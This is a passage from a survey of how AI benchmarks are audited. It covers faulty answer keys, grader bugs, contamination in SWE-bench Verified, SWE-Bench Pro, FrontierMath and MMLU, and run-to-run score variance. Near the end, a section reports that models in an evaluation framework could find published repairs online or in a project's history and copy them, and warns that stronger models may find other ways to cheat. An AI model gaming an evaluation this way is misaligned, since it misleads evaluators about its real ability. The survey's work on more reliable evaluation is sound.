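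The experts had missed things too. In one task, the instructions asked for all the significant genes, but the reference solution had an undisclosed step that removed two samples before the analysis. All five models flagged this, though the experts' revisions did not mention it. Tu and colleagues suggest that the experts overlooked the removal because the person who wrote the solution knew the scientific reason for it. The list of 24 issues the experts found is therefore incomplete, and the 54% catch rate applies only to the kinds of faults experts notice.

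In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) built an auditor that can open files and run commands while it investigates. They argue that complete lists of faults are scarce because the experts who could write them are usually the benchmark's own authors, who overlooked the faults in the first place. They think the best evidence comes from repairs that maintainers make for their own reasons.

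The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, had proposed such repairs without seeing the audit. Wang and colleagues counted 21 issues that these repairs addressed, and their auditor had found 14 of them, or 67%. With so few issues, the 95% range is about 45% to 83%. On BIXBench, the auditor found 15 of the 24 issues, and BenchGuard found 13 using the same model. On ScienceAgentBench, each found 10 of the 12. A difference of two issues is too small to establish that one auditor is better.

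These rates are not fairly comparable with the 25% to 33% that medical reviewers achieved, because the two groups had different jobs. The medical reviewers had only a manuscript and could stop once they had grounds to reject it, while the AI auditors had the underlying files and instructions to list every problem. Experimenters planted the errors in the medical manuscripts, whereas the errors the AI auditors looked for arose naturally. On BIXBench, the experts' revisions also serve as the answer key, so the experts would score 100% by definition. A fair comparison would give people and AI auditors the same tasks, with errors that neither had helped to find.

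### Precision and missed errors

Precision, the share of a reviewer's findings that are correct, is easier to measure than a catch rate because experts need to check only the items the reviewer flagged. But it doesn't count the errors the reviewer missed, and Truong and colleagues' statistical search for suspect benchmark questions shows how large that omission can be.

Their method calculates three statistics for each question from the results of many models on the same benchmark. The first, the item-total correlation, compares the models' results on the question with their total scores. It is negative if the models that pass the question tend to do worse overall.

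The second, the tetrachoric correlation, compares the question with one other question at a time. It assumes that a model passes a question when its underlying level of performance on that question exceeds some threshold, and it estimates how closely the underlying levels for the two questions are related. Suppose 80 models take two questions and half of them pass each one. If the questions were unrelated, about 20 models would pass both. If only 10 do, the ordinary correlation between the results is −0.5 and the tetrachoric correlation is −0.71. Truong and colleagues average the question's tetrachoric correlations with all the other questions in the benchmark.

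The third statistic, item scalability, measures how strongly a question's results vary together with those of each other question, adds up these measurements, and compares the total with the total expected by chance.

If a benchmark measures one ability, all three statistics should be positive for a sound question, apart from chance variation. The same should hold for a benchmark that measures several abilities if models that are good at one tend to be good at the others, and if no question penalizes an ability. False alarms become likely when an ability that helps on some questions hurts on others.

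A real fault can produce the same pattern. One prompt in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, asked in heavy slang for a story about a scheming South Asian "bird" who runs a technology company. Models that didn't realize "bird" meant a woman wrote about actual birds and got better safety scores.

Truong and colleagues took the 50 questions with the most suspicious tetrachoric correlations from each of nine benchmarks and had reviewers check them. In the benchmark where the method did best, 42 of the 50 were faulty, a precision of 84%. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), the university's own article about the research, presents 84% as the result across all nine benchmarks, but in the paper it is the highest of the nine results.

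Precision of 84% does not measure how many faults the method missed. If a benchmark of 1,000 questions had 60 faulty ones, finding 42 of them would be a catch rate of 70%, but if it had 420, the catch rate would be 10%. Precision is 84% in both cases, and only a check of the unflagged questions could distinguish them. For seven of the nine benchmarks, Truong and colleagues knew of no earlier systematic revision that could provide such a check.

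An earlier revision of GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, had marked 88 of its 997 questions as invalid, which made it possible to estimate a catch rate. A list of 50 questions could include at most 57% of those 88. Known faults were common near the top of the method's ranking and much rarer further down, and each of the three statistics missed some that another caught. None of the three can detect an error in the answer key that makes every model fail, because strong and weak models then get the same result on that question.

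The list of 88 was also incomplete. An expert who followed the method's rankings found 16 invalid questions that the earlier revision had missed. That revision had looked only for ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys, not for faults in the grader. The grader used with GSM8K on HELM, a public leaderboard, rejected "$7.00" where the answer key had "$7". When Truong and colleagues examined the first 100 questions with grading included, about 30 had faults, and about 28 of those were grading problems, which a reviewer using the earlier definition would have missed even with a perfect catch rate.

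The method also needs a varied set of models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations, because models with similar training tend to make the same mistakes.

Wang and colleagues' auditor, by contrast, could examine any benchmark with checkable answers, but it produced far more findings than people could verify. It reported major issues in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The researchers checked 56 of the major findings by hand and judged 73% fully correct and 91% at least partly correct.

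To estimate the share of tasks that really have major faults, a reader needs both precision and the catch rate:

true share = flagged share × precision / catch rate

If 25.7% of tasks are flagged, 73% of flags are correct (the precision) and review catches 67% of errors (the catch rate from Terminal-Bench 2), then an estimated 28% of tasks have errors. This is close to the flagged share because false flags and missed errors nearly cancel. The 95% range for the catch rate gives estimates from 23% to 42%. The calculation is only an illustration, because the precision and catch rate describe individual findings rather than whole tasks and come from different benchmarks.

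The large audit's catch rate may also be lower than 67%, because the auditor had only the tasks and scoring code. On Terminal-Bench 2, it could also read transcripts of models attempting the tasks. When Wang and colleagues ran both kinds of audit on the same benchmarks, the audit without transcripts flagged on average 53% of the major issues flagged by the audit with transcripts.

Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. Scores would rise if the tasks were broken, but they would also rise if the auditor had mistaken hard tasks for broken ones. Wang and colleagues tested for that mistake and report that failed attempts did not account for the additional findings from transcripts. The hand-checked sample is more direct evidence that most of the faults are real.

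### When the audit produces its own result

A bug in an audit's code can produce a spurious finding about the benchmark. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) records the bugs encountered during an audit of five safety benchmarks with two small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B.

In their audit, Li and colleagues altered the questions and measured how much the scores changed. Scores should stay about the same when only the layout or phrasing changes, but they should usually move when the substance of the question changes. The audit's ratio is the effect of changing the substance divided by the effect of changing the layout or the phrasing, whichever is larger. If changing the substance moves scores by 0.20 and the larger of the other two effects is 0.02, the ratio is 10, which suggests that scores on the benchmark depend mainly on substance. The divisor is always set to at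 least 0.01 to avoid dividing by zero.

In the first failure, the altered prompts never reached the scorer. Li and colleagues had relabelled the answer options and updated the file that displayed the questions, but not the separate file in which the scorer built its prompts. On two benchmarks, TruthfulQA and BBQ, the model therefore received every relabelled question in its original form. When they checked the display file, only 0.2% and 1.8% of the changes appeared to have been lost. A bug like this makes a benchmark look perfectly insensitive to wording. In the example above, the wording effect would fall to zero and the ratio would double to 20.

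The second failure was in extracting answers from the responses. A search pattern found an answer in only 44% of Qwen's responses to TruthfulQA, and the code counted the rest as wrong. Any alteration that led Qwen to phrase its responses differently could change the score, even if its answers stayed the same.

Li and colleagues classify three more bugs as departures from a benchmark's intended scoring rules. CrowS-Pairs presents two versions of a sentence, one more stereotypical than the other, and the code treated the more stereotypical version as the correct answer. Mistral almost always preferred the stereotypical version, so it scored 0.99, which looked like excellent fairness. On TruthfulQA, the software always listed the correct answers first, which rewards any model that tends to choose the first option, and Qwen received a perfect score.

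The third scoring bug affected ToxiGen, a test of recognizing toxic text. The scorer compared the probabilities of two answer words but searched for them only among the model's 50 most likely next words. On most questions neither word was on that list, so the scorer defaulted to the more common answer. Rewording the questions then had exactly zero effect. Li and colleagues had introduced this bug while fixing the one that lost the altered prompts, and noticed it only when they inspected the raw probabilities.

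The fourth failure concerns margins of error. Each altered question belongs with its original, and a question that is hard in one form is usually hard in the other. If A and B are the two average scores, then

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Code that resamples the originals and the altered versions separately ignores the covariance between them, which usually makes the margin of error too wide. An auditor could then dismiss a real effect as noise. The evidence for this failure is weaker than for the others, because it comes from one model outside the main study and Li and colleagues had no direct comparison of the results before and after the repair.

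The last failure is misreading a correct number. BBQ tests for social bias by changing which group a question mentions, and a fair model should give the same answer each time. Qwen's score did not change at all. This looks like a broken benchmark on the audit's ratio, but a perfectly fair model's score would not change either. The result is also poor evidence of fairness, because Qwen answered only 34% of these three-option questions correctly, about the same as guessing.

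Li and colleagues propose six checks. Auditors should compare the prompts the scorer receives with the originals, and make sure that any search pattern can parse at least 95% of responses. Before anyone calculates a ratio, the model's unaltered score should be clearly better than guessing, and the wording changes should have a measurable effect. Auditors should calculate margins of error with each question paired with its altered versions. The report should state whether a good model's score should change or stay the same. After every repair, auditors should inspect the raw scores and write a test that would have failed on the old code.

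None of Li and colleagues' ten combinations of model and benchmark qualified as confirmed evidence, which was certain in advance because they had not fully implemented the last two checks. Two combinations failed a numerical check, three relied on scorers that nobody had validated, and three used a benchmark that did not suit the ratio or whose scorer ignored the altered text. The remaining two, both on TruthfulQA, had none of these problems, but they were classed only as exploratory because of the two unfinished checks.

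They also want auditors to publish a log of each bug, how they found it, and how much the headline number changed after the fix. Without a log, a reader can't distinguish a repaired audit from one whose bugs nobody noticed. Like BenchGuard's 12 defects, the log is limited to what the team found. Li and colleagues considered planting faults in a working audit instead, but that requires knowing in advance which faults to plant.

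## Audits of published benchmarks

Commonly used benchmarks have no complete list of errors to test an audit against. However, some well-known ones have had two or three reviews, and each later review gives a rough idea of how much the earlier ones missed.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, measures whether a model can fix real problems reported in 12 open-source Python projects. A programmer had already fixed each problem. The model receives the report and the code from before that fix, then writes its own fix without seeing the tests used to check it. It passes if the tests for the original fix now succeed and the tests that succeeded before still do.

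Some tests in the SWE-bench coding benchmark rejected correct repairs, and some of its issue reports were too vague to act on. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks, with three engineers reviewing each task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. AI developers adopted the new set as a standard measure to report when they announced models.

Progress on SWE-bench Verified later slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. This raised the question of whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that one of its models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. The reviewers found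 serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required specific implementation details. In 26, the tests checked for features that were not in the task description. The other seven had various other faults.

One of the 82, pylint-4551, comes from Pylint, a tool for checking Python code. Pylint includes a program that draws diagrams of other programs. A user complained that it ignored type hints, the notes that state what kind of value a variable holds. The programmer who fixed this wrote a helper function named `get_annotation`, which the test file imports by name, but the task description doesn't mention that name. If a model adds the feature correctly but calls its function something else, the test file stops with an import error before checking any diagrams. Three engineers reviewed this task in 2024, and it was still included in the benchmark.

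The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the 500, which is a minimum because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Since o3 solved those reliably, few of them can have tests that reject every reasonable repair. But their tests could easily accept bad repairs, which would make the tasks easier to solve reliably. The audit was one-sided in the sense described earlier, and its 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that OpenAI chose because a model had trouble with them.

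OpenAI also found contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a statement that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1 or 4.2.

To see how widespread such memorization was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about every task, for up to 15 turns each. A judge model rated how much task-specific detail the models revealed. GPT-5 could see the real repair and might have revealed it, so a second judge checked the strongest cases for leaks. All three models could reproduce parts of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, reproduced details of the description and the repair word for word.

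Strict tests lower the score of a model that has to work out a repair, while memorization raises the score of a model that already knows what the tests require. The 31 tasks account for 6.2 points on the 500-task benchmark, slightly more than the progress of the preceding six months. A model that had never seen the tasks could therefore rank below an equally capable model that had. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where its contamination test had found fewer and milder cases of contamination.

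### SWE-Bench Pro

That recommendation lasted until July 2026. SWE-Bench Pro has longer and more realistic tasks, 731 of which are public. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI audited the benchmark in two stages. First, an automated filter checked each task's instructions, its tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.

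OpenAI then had those 286 tasks reviewed in two ways. In the first review, AI agents with access to the project's code ran the tests and investigated why attempts had failed. They could study nearby code to see whether a careful programmer would infer a requirement that seemed to be missing. After several rounds on each task, a researcher read the agents' summaries and made the final decision. In this review, 200 tasks were judged broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second review, five software engineers examined each task and formed a view before reading the filter's analysis. They identified 249 tasks as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's estimate of "about 30%" lies between the two.

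The biggest disagreement was over tests that check too little. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks (about 69), compared with 4.1% (about 30) in the agents' review. OpenAI concludes that the agents' review was conservative. The engineers may also have been too severe. They saw only tasks that the filter had flagged, so the audit did not measure how often they would call a sound task broken.

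Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag. If a tenth of them had faults, the engineers' total would rise from 249 to about 294, or 40% of the benchmark. Checking a small random sample would have reduced this uncertainty. If the engineers had checked 60 of these tasks and found no faults, they could have been about 95% confident that no more than 5% of the 445, or 22 tasks, were faulty. This would have added about a fifth to their workload.

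The model with the top score, 80.3%, failed 19.7% of the tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, it must have passed broken tasks making up at least 10.3% of the benchmark, or about 75 tasks. The minimum is 105 tasks by the engineers' count and 56 by the agents' count. These minimums assume that every task the model failed was broken, so the real number is probably higher.

Weak tests explain some of this, because a task whose tests check too little is broken but easy to pass. But they can't explain all of it. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in only 69 tasks, so at least 36 of the 105 must have had another main fault, such as an unstated requirement, that should have made passing harder.

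Contamination could account for some of those passes, since a model that has memorized the original repair can supply the names and details the tests expect. OpenAI's earlier probes found some contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, though no model reproduced a complete repair. A model might also have found the published repair during the attempt and copied it. Some broken tasks are unfair but not impossible. A model may guess an unstated function name because it is the obvious one in that project, and OpenAI accepts that some models might do so in the Pylint task.

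The audit therefore doesn't give a corrected score. Removing the 249 tasks the engineers flagged leaves 482. The top model passed 587 tasks in all, so it passed between 338 and 482 of the remaining tasks, a score of 70% to 100%. Its per-task results would give the exact score. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark without publishing a repaired version.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI repaired its benchmark, FrontierMath, which consists of unpublished mathematics problems that usually take specialists hours or days. Tiers 1–3 contain most of the problems, and Tier 4 contains the rest, which are exceptionally difficult. A program compares the model's answer with the recorded one. Answers are large numbers or complicated expressions, so a model can hardly ever pass by guessing.

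More than 60 mathematicians helped develop the first version of the FrontierMath benchmark, and experts reviewed every problem. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) report in *FrontierMath* that a second review of a random subsample found errors needing correction in about 1 problem in 20, a rate they considered comparable to those of other major benchmarks.

This estimate influenced how people read the scores. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) puts the launch estimate at 7% and mentions known, uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems. Across all recorded runs, models had solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, or 57%, at least once. The article tentatively estimates that unlimited runs would raise this to at most 70%. Of the remaining 30%, it allows a cautious 10% for faulty problems and concludes that the other 20%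 were probably beyond the models of the day.

*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems in early 2026. One fault was in the grader, so the staff regraded the saved answers and found that five model configurations had been right. The other fault was in the problem's wording, so the saved answers were answers to the wrong question. Epoch AI corrected the wording and reran the problem on every model that had scored above 10% on the tier. Only two configurations solved it, and both had also gained from the regrading. The tier has 48 private problems, so each is worth about two percentage points.

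In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a much larger, AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check them all before new scores came out. A month later, the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* listed 135 problems as corrected and 12 as removed, together 42% of the original 350.

The second review at launch rightly used a random sample, and chance cannot plausibly explain why it found faults in only 5% of problems. If the sample held only 20 problems, 42% of all problems were faulty, and reviewers recognized every fault, they would have found at most one faulty problem about three times in 10,000. The reviewers much more likely missed most of the faults. If the true rate was already 42%, they caught roughly one faulty problem in eight. This figure is rough because Epoch AI added problems later and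 may have counted some faults in 2026 that the first reviewers would have tolerated. A random sample can precisely estimate the share of problems in which a particular kind of reviewer notices an error without showing how many problems contain one.

The corrections also cast doubt on the forecast from 2025. Of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, 128 had errors and 172 (57%) did not, and models had solved the same percentage at least once. The match may be partly a coincidence, because models can solve some faulty problems and had probably not yet solved every sound one. Even so, many of the problems that looked too hard for the models may instead have had an incorrect recorded answer.

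Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says the correction raised all models' scores and left their rankings similar. Before the correction, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported scores of 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4 for GPT-5.4 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the corrected version with 87% and 88%, respectively. Because these are different models, the gap reflects both the correction and real progress.

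The correction alone could have raised a model's score from 50% to 87%, matching Fable 5's, with no change in ability. This would happen if the model had failed every faulty problem in Tiers 1–3, since it would then have solved 50 of every 57 sound ones. Rankings might survive the correction. OpenAI listed Gemini 3.1 Pro at 36.9% on the uncorrected version. If it too had failed every faulty problem, it would score 64% on the sound ones and still trail GPT-5.4 Pro, by 23 points instead of 13.

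Later scores offer some evidence that the corrections were right. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, a page that compares that model with others, lists a best score of 100% on the corrected Tier 4. A model therefore matched every recorded answer, which would be very unlikely if many of those answers were still wrong. The evidence is weaker because AI played a part in the correction. Where a model helped find the new answer, a similar model is more likely to agree with it even if it is wrong.

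Another possible reason for high scores is that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and can see many of the problems and solutions, though Epoch AI withholds the rest. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, however, the model solved 25% of the problems OpenAI can see and 55% of those it can't. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant.

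### Wrong keys in MMLU

MMLU is a multiple-choice test with about 14,000 questions in 57 academic subjects. In 2024, researchers had experts recheck part of it and published the result as MMLU-Redux. Their paper, *Are We Done with MMLU?*, estimates that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors.

In December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder published a cheaper way to look for wrong answer keys. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that they gave 5,406 questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and found 69 questions on which all 12 models gave the same answer and the key had a different one.

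One question asked what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports an entertainment system made in China. According to the answer key, both fall. All 12 models correctly answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. The purchase raises spending and imports by the same amount, and the calculation of GDP subtracts imports.

The answer key was wrong in 63 of the 69 cases, and Yue and Vance left the other six unresolved. The models' shared answer was right in 61 of the 63. Of the other two questions, one had no fully correct option and one had a different correct answer. An adjudicator who knows that 12 models agree may lean towards their answer, but experts had listed 34 of the wrong keys in MMLU-Redux two years earlier, and the other 29 were new.

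When all the models reject a key, it is therefore very likely wrong, but they do not unanimously reject every wrong key. MMLU-Redux had corrected 85 keys among the questions in the study, and the 12 models unanimously rejected only 34 of them. The method would have missed the other 51, or 60%.

Part of the reason is that unanimity is a strict condition. If each model independently had a 93% chance of giving the right answer where the answer key was wrong, all 12 would do so only 42% of the time. Flagging questions when only 10 or 11 models agree would catch more wrong keys but also produce more false alarms.

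A looser rule would still miss errors that the models share with the key. If the person who wrote a question held a common misconception, and the models learned it too from textbooks and websites, their wrong answers would match the key and the question would look easy. Contamination has the same effect, since a model that has memorized the test will repeat the test's mistakes. *Are We Done with MMLU?* reports that models sometimes gave the recorded answer to questions where that answer was wrong, and treats this as possible evidence of memorization.

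Applying the capture–recapture formula to the two lists gives a rough estimate of how many wrong keys both missed. If the experts behind MMLU-Redux had checked all 5,406 questions, the estimated total would be 85 × 63 / 34, or about 158 wrong keys. The lists together contain 114, so about 44 would remain. Like most estimates of this kind, this one is probably too low.

The method does find the wrong keys that make every model fail, which Truong and colleagues' statistical search can't detect.

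### Errors that pass their own checks

Many answer keys come from a program that works out the answers. If the program is wrong, running it again won't reveal the error, because it will give the same wrong answer. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) found several errors of this sort when they audited nine benchmarks in which models apply written rules, such as tax law, to individual cases.

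OpenExempt, one of the nine, covers how much of a bankrupt person's property the law protects from creditors. For one $8,200 car, the benchmark's reference calculation applied a legal provision once and gave a maximum protected value of $4,450, but its final answer applied the provision twice and protected the full $8,200. Rerunning the reference calculation gave $4,450 again. Xiao and Cai noticed the problem because two parts of the benchmark contradicted each other, and they found the same conflict in 33 of the 100 cases they examined. They don't claim to know which figure is legally correct.

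Two errors can also cancel. In one DeonticBench case, a taxpayer, Alice, supports her father, Bob, and the law allows $2,000 for each of them. The reference program counted Bob twice and left Alice out. The total was still $4,000, so the program passed a check on the final tax. It would give the wrong total for a taxpayer with no dependants or with two. DeonticBench also released these programs for training models, so a model could learn the faulty method from them.

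In RuleArena Tax, the taxpayer must subtract one line of the tax form from another and enter zero if the result is negative. The program that produced the final answers left out the second step, which affected 27 of the 300 recorded answers. In one case it carried forward −$1,090 instead of zero, so the answer key listed a $387 refund when the taxpayer owed $703. The benchmark had a separate program for checking individual rules, which applied the step correctly, but nobody had compared the two programs closely enough to notice the difference.

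Some errors change the model's behaviour as well as its score. OpenExempt includes the results of earlier calculations, some of them inconsistent, as solved steps in later tasks. Xiao and Cai modified one task, adding assumptions so that it had a definite right answer, and tested three models on 69 cases. Claude Haiku 5.5 answered 50 correctly with the benchmark's original steps, 68 with corrected steps, and all 69 with no steps. Correcting the steps made less difference to GPT-6 Luna, which went from 66 to 68, and Gemma 4, which went from 65 to 64. Both also answered all 69 correctly with no steps. When errors in a benchmark have affected a model's answers, reviewers have to run the task again, because regrading the old answers can't show how the model would have done without those errors.

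The audit also found false passes. TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of simulated office work, has a task in which an AI agent must tell each manager what some equipment costs and whether the budget covers it. Xiao and Cai submitted replies that gave the correct costs but the wrong answer about the budget, and the grader gave the replies full marks.

These cases show that such errors exist, but not how common they are. Xiao and Cai chose benchmarks whose code they could inspect and looked closely at selected cases. They interpreted the rules with help from AI models but without a legal expert. They dropped one of their proposed corrections after deciding it was a false alarm.

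### What corrections do to scores and rankings

A question that every model fails lowers all scores equally, so deleting it can't change the models' ranking. In *From Small to Large* (2026), all 12 models missed the same 107 medical benchmark questions. Claude Opus 5.5, acting as auditor, judged the answer key wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of them.

The study also looked at 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed, because these decide close comparisons. The auditor objected to only 60 of their answer keys, or 13%, compared with 61% for the questions that every model missed. Removing all 125 disputed questions left the order of the 12 models unchanged. So an audit that starts with the questions every model missed will find many faults per hour of work, but most won't affect which model comes first.

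Revising a benchmark can change model rankings a great deal. In *Fantastic Bugs*, Truong and colleagues cite a case in which DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second-highest after other researchers revised a benchmark. Such a jump happens most easily when most models have similar scores, because a few faulty questions can then outweigh the real differences between them.

Grading faults are more likely to change the ranking of models when their effect depends on how a model writes. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) examined graders for benchmarks that combine images and text. On one benchmark, MMAD, changing only the rule for scoring the same outputs moved a score by 22 points. The rule made no difference for the three models that replied with a single letter. The fault appeared only when a model gave a long, unclear reply and the software had to infer which option it meant, so a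 team that tested its grader only on models that reply with a letter would have missed it. According to the paper, as few as three points often separate first place from fifth.

Xiao and Cai measured this kind of effect by regrading saved answers from three models. The table shows correct answers, except in the last row, which shows average scores.

| Correction | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna | Gemma 4 31B |
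|---|---|---|---|
| RuleArena Tax: enter zero for negative results (300 cases) | 209 → 224 | 241 → 261 | 195 → 220 |
| LegalBench tax questions: read decimal points, accept zero (96 cases) | 8 → 91 | 9 → 87 | 8 → 88 |
| ConditionalQA: count missing answers as wrong (285 questions) | 58.6% → 58.6% | 52.3% → 47.9% | 58.0% → 47.2% |

On RuleArena Tax, the ranking stayed the same, but Haiku's lead over Gemma shrank from 14 cases to four. One of Haiku's answers was regraded from right to wrong because its several mistakes had happened to add up to the faulty recorded answer.

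The LegalBench scorer deleted decimal points, so it treated $259,487.13 as almost $26 million. A model that was bad at tax law might also score 8 out of 96, so a reader could not have detected the fault from the total alone. Other people had reported the fault before Xiao and Cai measured its effect. Luna ranked first before the correction and last after it, although the margins were small and each model had answered each question only once.

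In ConditionalQA, the correction lowered scores. The official scorer skipped any question missing from a model's answer file. Gemma's file had no entry for 53 of the 285 questions, so its average covered only the other 232. Counting the missing answers as wrong dropped Gemma from a close second to third. Skipping missing answers favours a model that fails to answer, and the average doesn't show this. An evaluator might still defend leaving them out, because some of them came from badly formatted output.

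### Why the later reviewers found more

The 2026 audits had better tools than earlier reviews. OpenAI says that benchmark flaws are easier to find now because models can inspect instructions, tests and attempts in more depth than was previously practical. The AI-assisted review of FrontierMath supports this, since it flagged errors in a third of problems that mathematicians had already approved. A specialist needs hours or days to check the answer to a typical problem independently, and few peer reviewers would do that for every problem they receive, whereas a model that can solve the problem can check it routinely.

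Later reviewers also had more attempts to study. They could look at 64 runs of o3 on the Pylint task, which nobody had in 2024, and see reasonable repairs repeatedly fail with the same import error. To find that fault by reading, an engineer has to imagine a repair different from the one in front of them and notice that the tests would reject it, whereas failed attempts supply those alternative repairs.

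Benchmark errors also become easier to notice as models improve, because a correct answer can be marked wrong only if a model gives one. When FrontierMath appeared, the best models scored under 2%. Even if they had failed every faulty problem, they would have scored only about 3.5% on the sound ones, so the errors lowered their scores by at most about 1.5 points. For a model scoring 50%, the same errors could lower the score by 37 points. Early auditors would have found few correct answers marked wrong, and could have concluded that the errors hardly mattered.

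Developers also have more reason to audit a benchmark as their models' scores rise. A developer whose models score 2% can gain very little by disputing the answer key. When scores stall near 80%, bad tasks may account for most of the remaining failures, so the developer has a reason to pay six engineers to review each task. This incentive favours looking for correct solutions that were marked wrong. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified fits that pattern, since it started from tasks that OpenAI's own model had failed. Its SWE-Bench Pro audit fits less well. OpenAI had publicly endorsed that benchmark and models were scoring 80% on it, but the audit reported weak tests that made some of those passes doubtful.

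The second reviews of SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath used stronger models, more evidence and more labour than the first, and perhaps a stricter definition of a fault. No study has separated the effects of these differences. On SWE-Bench Pro, two careful reviews of the same 286 tasks in the same period differed by 49 in the number of tasks they judged faulty, so some of the increase from one year to another may come from how strictly reviewers define a fault. An experiment could test this by having engineers review tasks from the 2024 review with and without the later models' attempts, using the same definition of a fault in both cases.

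## Running the evaluation again

An auditor can find a wrong answer key by reading it, but someone has to run the evaluation again to find out whether a model's score depended on a lucky run, an overloaded server or an unusual setting.

The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists, calls a result reproducible if another team can obtain it with the original team's materials, and replicable if another team can obtain it with its own. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) adopt these definitions in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, but note that researchers sometimes give the two words contradictory meanings. Describing what the second team changes is clearer. If the team keeps both the tasks and the settings, it can expose luck, crashes and misreported numbers. If it keeps the tasks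 but uses its own settings, it also learns how much the score depends on the first team's choices. Comparing scores can expose faults in the tasks or the grader only if the second team measures the same ability in a different way.

### The same tasks and settings

Two runs of the same evaluation rarely give exactly the same score. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran SWE-bench Verified ten times for each of 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature (a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words). Within each combination, the best and worst runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. A temperature of zero should in theory remove the randomness, but scores varied just as much, because rounding and parallel processing on the servers still cause small differences. Two attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of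 their text and went on to try different solutions.

If a model passes task i with probability pᵢ, the variance of its score over N fixed tasks is

Var(score) = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / N²

Tasks that a model always passes or always fails don't make its score vary between runs. With one scaffold, the coding model DeepSWE-preview passed 34.4% of tasks on average. Given five attempts at each task, it would pass 52.9% of them at least once but only 15.5% every time, so it would pass on some attempts and fail on others for more than a third of the tasks. The standard deviation of its score was 1.5 points, so two single runs would differ by more than three points about one time in six.

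The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit research organization, found a three-point gap when it reran one of OpenAI's evaluations. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, CAIS explains that it wanted to test every company's models with one simple scaffold, Terminus-2, which provides only a command line. To validate its setup, CAIS also tried to reproduce OpenAI's reported scores for three GPT-5.4 models using Codex, OpenAI's own coding scaffold.

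| Model | Reported by OpenAI | CAIS with Codex | CAIS with Terminus-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 54.7% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 50.7% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.4% | 52.1% | 37.4% |

By the formula above, a single run of 731 tasks at this level has a standard error of at most 1.8 points. The difference between two runs has a standard error of at most 2.6 points, so chance alone could explain GPT-5.4's three-point shortfall. But all three of CAIS's scores with Codex were lower than OpenAI's, so the setups may also differ slightly.

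CAIS found a more serious problem while preparing its runs. The framework that ran the tasks let models find the published repairs, either in a project's saved history or online. CAIS closed both routes before comparing scores and contributed its fixes to the framework, but it warns that stronger models may find other ways to cheat. Comparing scores might not have revealed the fault, because two teams using the same framework could both have got inflated scores.

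In another case, investigating a mismatch in scores did reveal its cause. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard, and that up to 6% of its attempts failed because of faults in the computing environment. The benchmark specifies how much memory and processing power each task should have. Anthropic's system stopped any attempt that exceeded these amounts, even briefly, while the leaderboard's system let attempts exceed them for short periods.

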